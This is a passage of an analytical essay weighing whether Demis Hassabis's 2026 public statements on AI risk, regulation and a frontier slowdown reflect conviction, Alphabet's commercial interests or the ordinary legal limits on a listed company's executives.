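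Remedies for AI's risks can also benefit the companies that propose them. In August 2026 Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed an industry letter warning that AI-enabled cyberattacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated. They asked AI labs to give their best models to organisations such as hospitals, and asked governments to help coordinate and pay for cyberdefence, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). The advice is sensible, and DeepMind's researchers had argued for strengthening society's defences more than a year earlier, but following it would also put more of the signatories' AI into more institutions.

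According to 程's account of his October interview with the Wall Street Journal, Hassabis responded to public fear of AI by arguing that people would accept it once it had cured serious diseases. Here too he has a commercial interest, since he also runs Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AI, and would profit if he were right. But his interest in science is much older than that company, and he could have found easier ways to make money than drug discovery.

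In September, the Associated Press asked what Anthropic and OpenAI had to gain from their warnings about AI. Its report, which Global News published as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, pointed in its headline to the companies' wish to shape how governments control AI. The same question applies to Google. The rules Hassabis prefers suit a large company, since a 30-day test would burden Google less than it would a small competitor. However, his plan would exempt models below the frontier, and The Decoder thought this answered the charge that he was using regulation to hold back smaller rivals. It is a good answer for startups and universities, but not for a smaller company trying to reach the frontier.

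Commercial advantage doesn't explain some of what DeepMind's leaders say in public. Compulsory testing could delay Gemini, and a coordinated slowdown would limit Google as well as OpenAI. In February 2025, while Google was racing to catch up, Hassabis told Axios that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe. That is an awkward admission for a competitor, although blaming the race also avoids blaming any particular company.

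His competitors' behaviour is also ambiguous. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, found it striking that leaders at Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were sounding alarms "all fairly independently". If warnings gave one company an edge, it would lose that edge once the others issued them too, which suggests that the leaders are reacting to something real in their own laboratories. But the companies also share an interest in favourable rules, and warnings could serve that interest even if every company issued them.

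### The July essay and the months after it

Hassabis's July 2026 essay is the best evidence that Alphabet does not prevent him from making serious proposals. In it, while chief executive of Google DeepMind, he suggested a federally backed watchdog that might one day block a Gemini release. He published the essay on his own page, and Axios called it a "personal manifesto". Pichai, his boss, praised it.

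The same facts can also support the view that Alphabet's interests restrain what DeepMind's leaders say. An essay on a personal page does not bind Google, which can share the credit without promising to follow the plan. The essay also contains no criticism of any Google decision and specifies no trigger for the slowdown. Pichai's praise could mean that he agreed, or that the company had made sure beforehand that the essay contained nothing to disagree with. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* calls the proposal good as far as it goes, but describes it as "the least you could do".

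Hassabis gave up his post as chief executive on 5 August. If the post had been holding him back, he should have become franker afterwards. In February, he had called for urgent research into AI's threats and for "smart regulation" of "the real risks", according to Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026). In September, he supported Amodei's appeal to slow frontier development, writing on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). That goes further than his remarks in February, but not much further than his answer at Davos in January, when he said he would favour a pause if everyone joined.

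He also waited until Altman and Musk had endorsed Amodei's appeal, which made his support less risky. In October he warned of more serious incidents but argued against regulating too early. None of this is a change in how he speaks in public. He made his boldest proposal three weeks before he stepped down, although he may already have known he would be leaving.

Hassabis's change of post is a weak test of whether Alphabet's interests limit what he says. He is still a senior figure there, so he has most of the same reasons for tact as before. Any effect they have on his public statements would show only if he left the company altogether, as Hinton did.

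### Ordinary limits, and what outsiders cannot see

Some of his caution would be normal for a senior executive of any listed company. US securities law forbids misleading statements about facts that matter to investors, and companies may not share such facts with selected investors first. An executive who casually revealed that the next model had failed a safety test could therefore cause legal trouble even if he was telling the truth. Confidentiality clauses and a general duty of loyalty also limit what executives can say.

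The law also penalizes companies for withholding some kinds of information. In 2024 Alphabet agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $350 million to settle a lawsuit by shareholders, who alleged that it had concealed a security flaw in its social network Google+. A company that knew of a serious fault in a model and told investors there were no problems could face a similar claim.

Lawsuits over harm give executives another reason to be careful. If Hassabis said that Google had released a model too early, anyone the model later injured could quote him in court. California's case against OpenAI shows that such lawsuits are no longer a remote possibility for AI companies. These limits explain why he says little about Google's own releases. They explain less well why he hasn't given a probability for the risk from AI, because an honest opinion about the future of AI is generally lawful,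 and Pichai was willing to call the risk "pretty high".

Much of the evidence that could separate the three explanations is private. Outsiders do not know whether Alphabet's lawyers or press officers edit what Hassabis publishes, which interviews he turns down, or what his contract allows him to say. They also cannot compare his public statements with what he tells ministers. It would be especially useful to know whether he ever asked Pichai to delay a model, and what Pichai answered. If Pichai refused, Hassabis's request would be strong evidence of conviction, and his silence about the refusal would be equally strong evidence of restraint.
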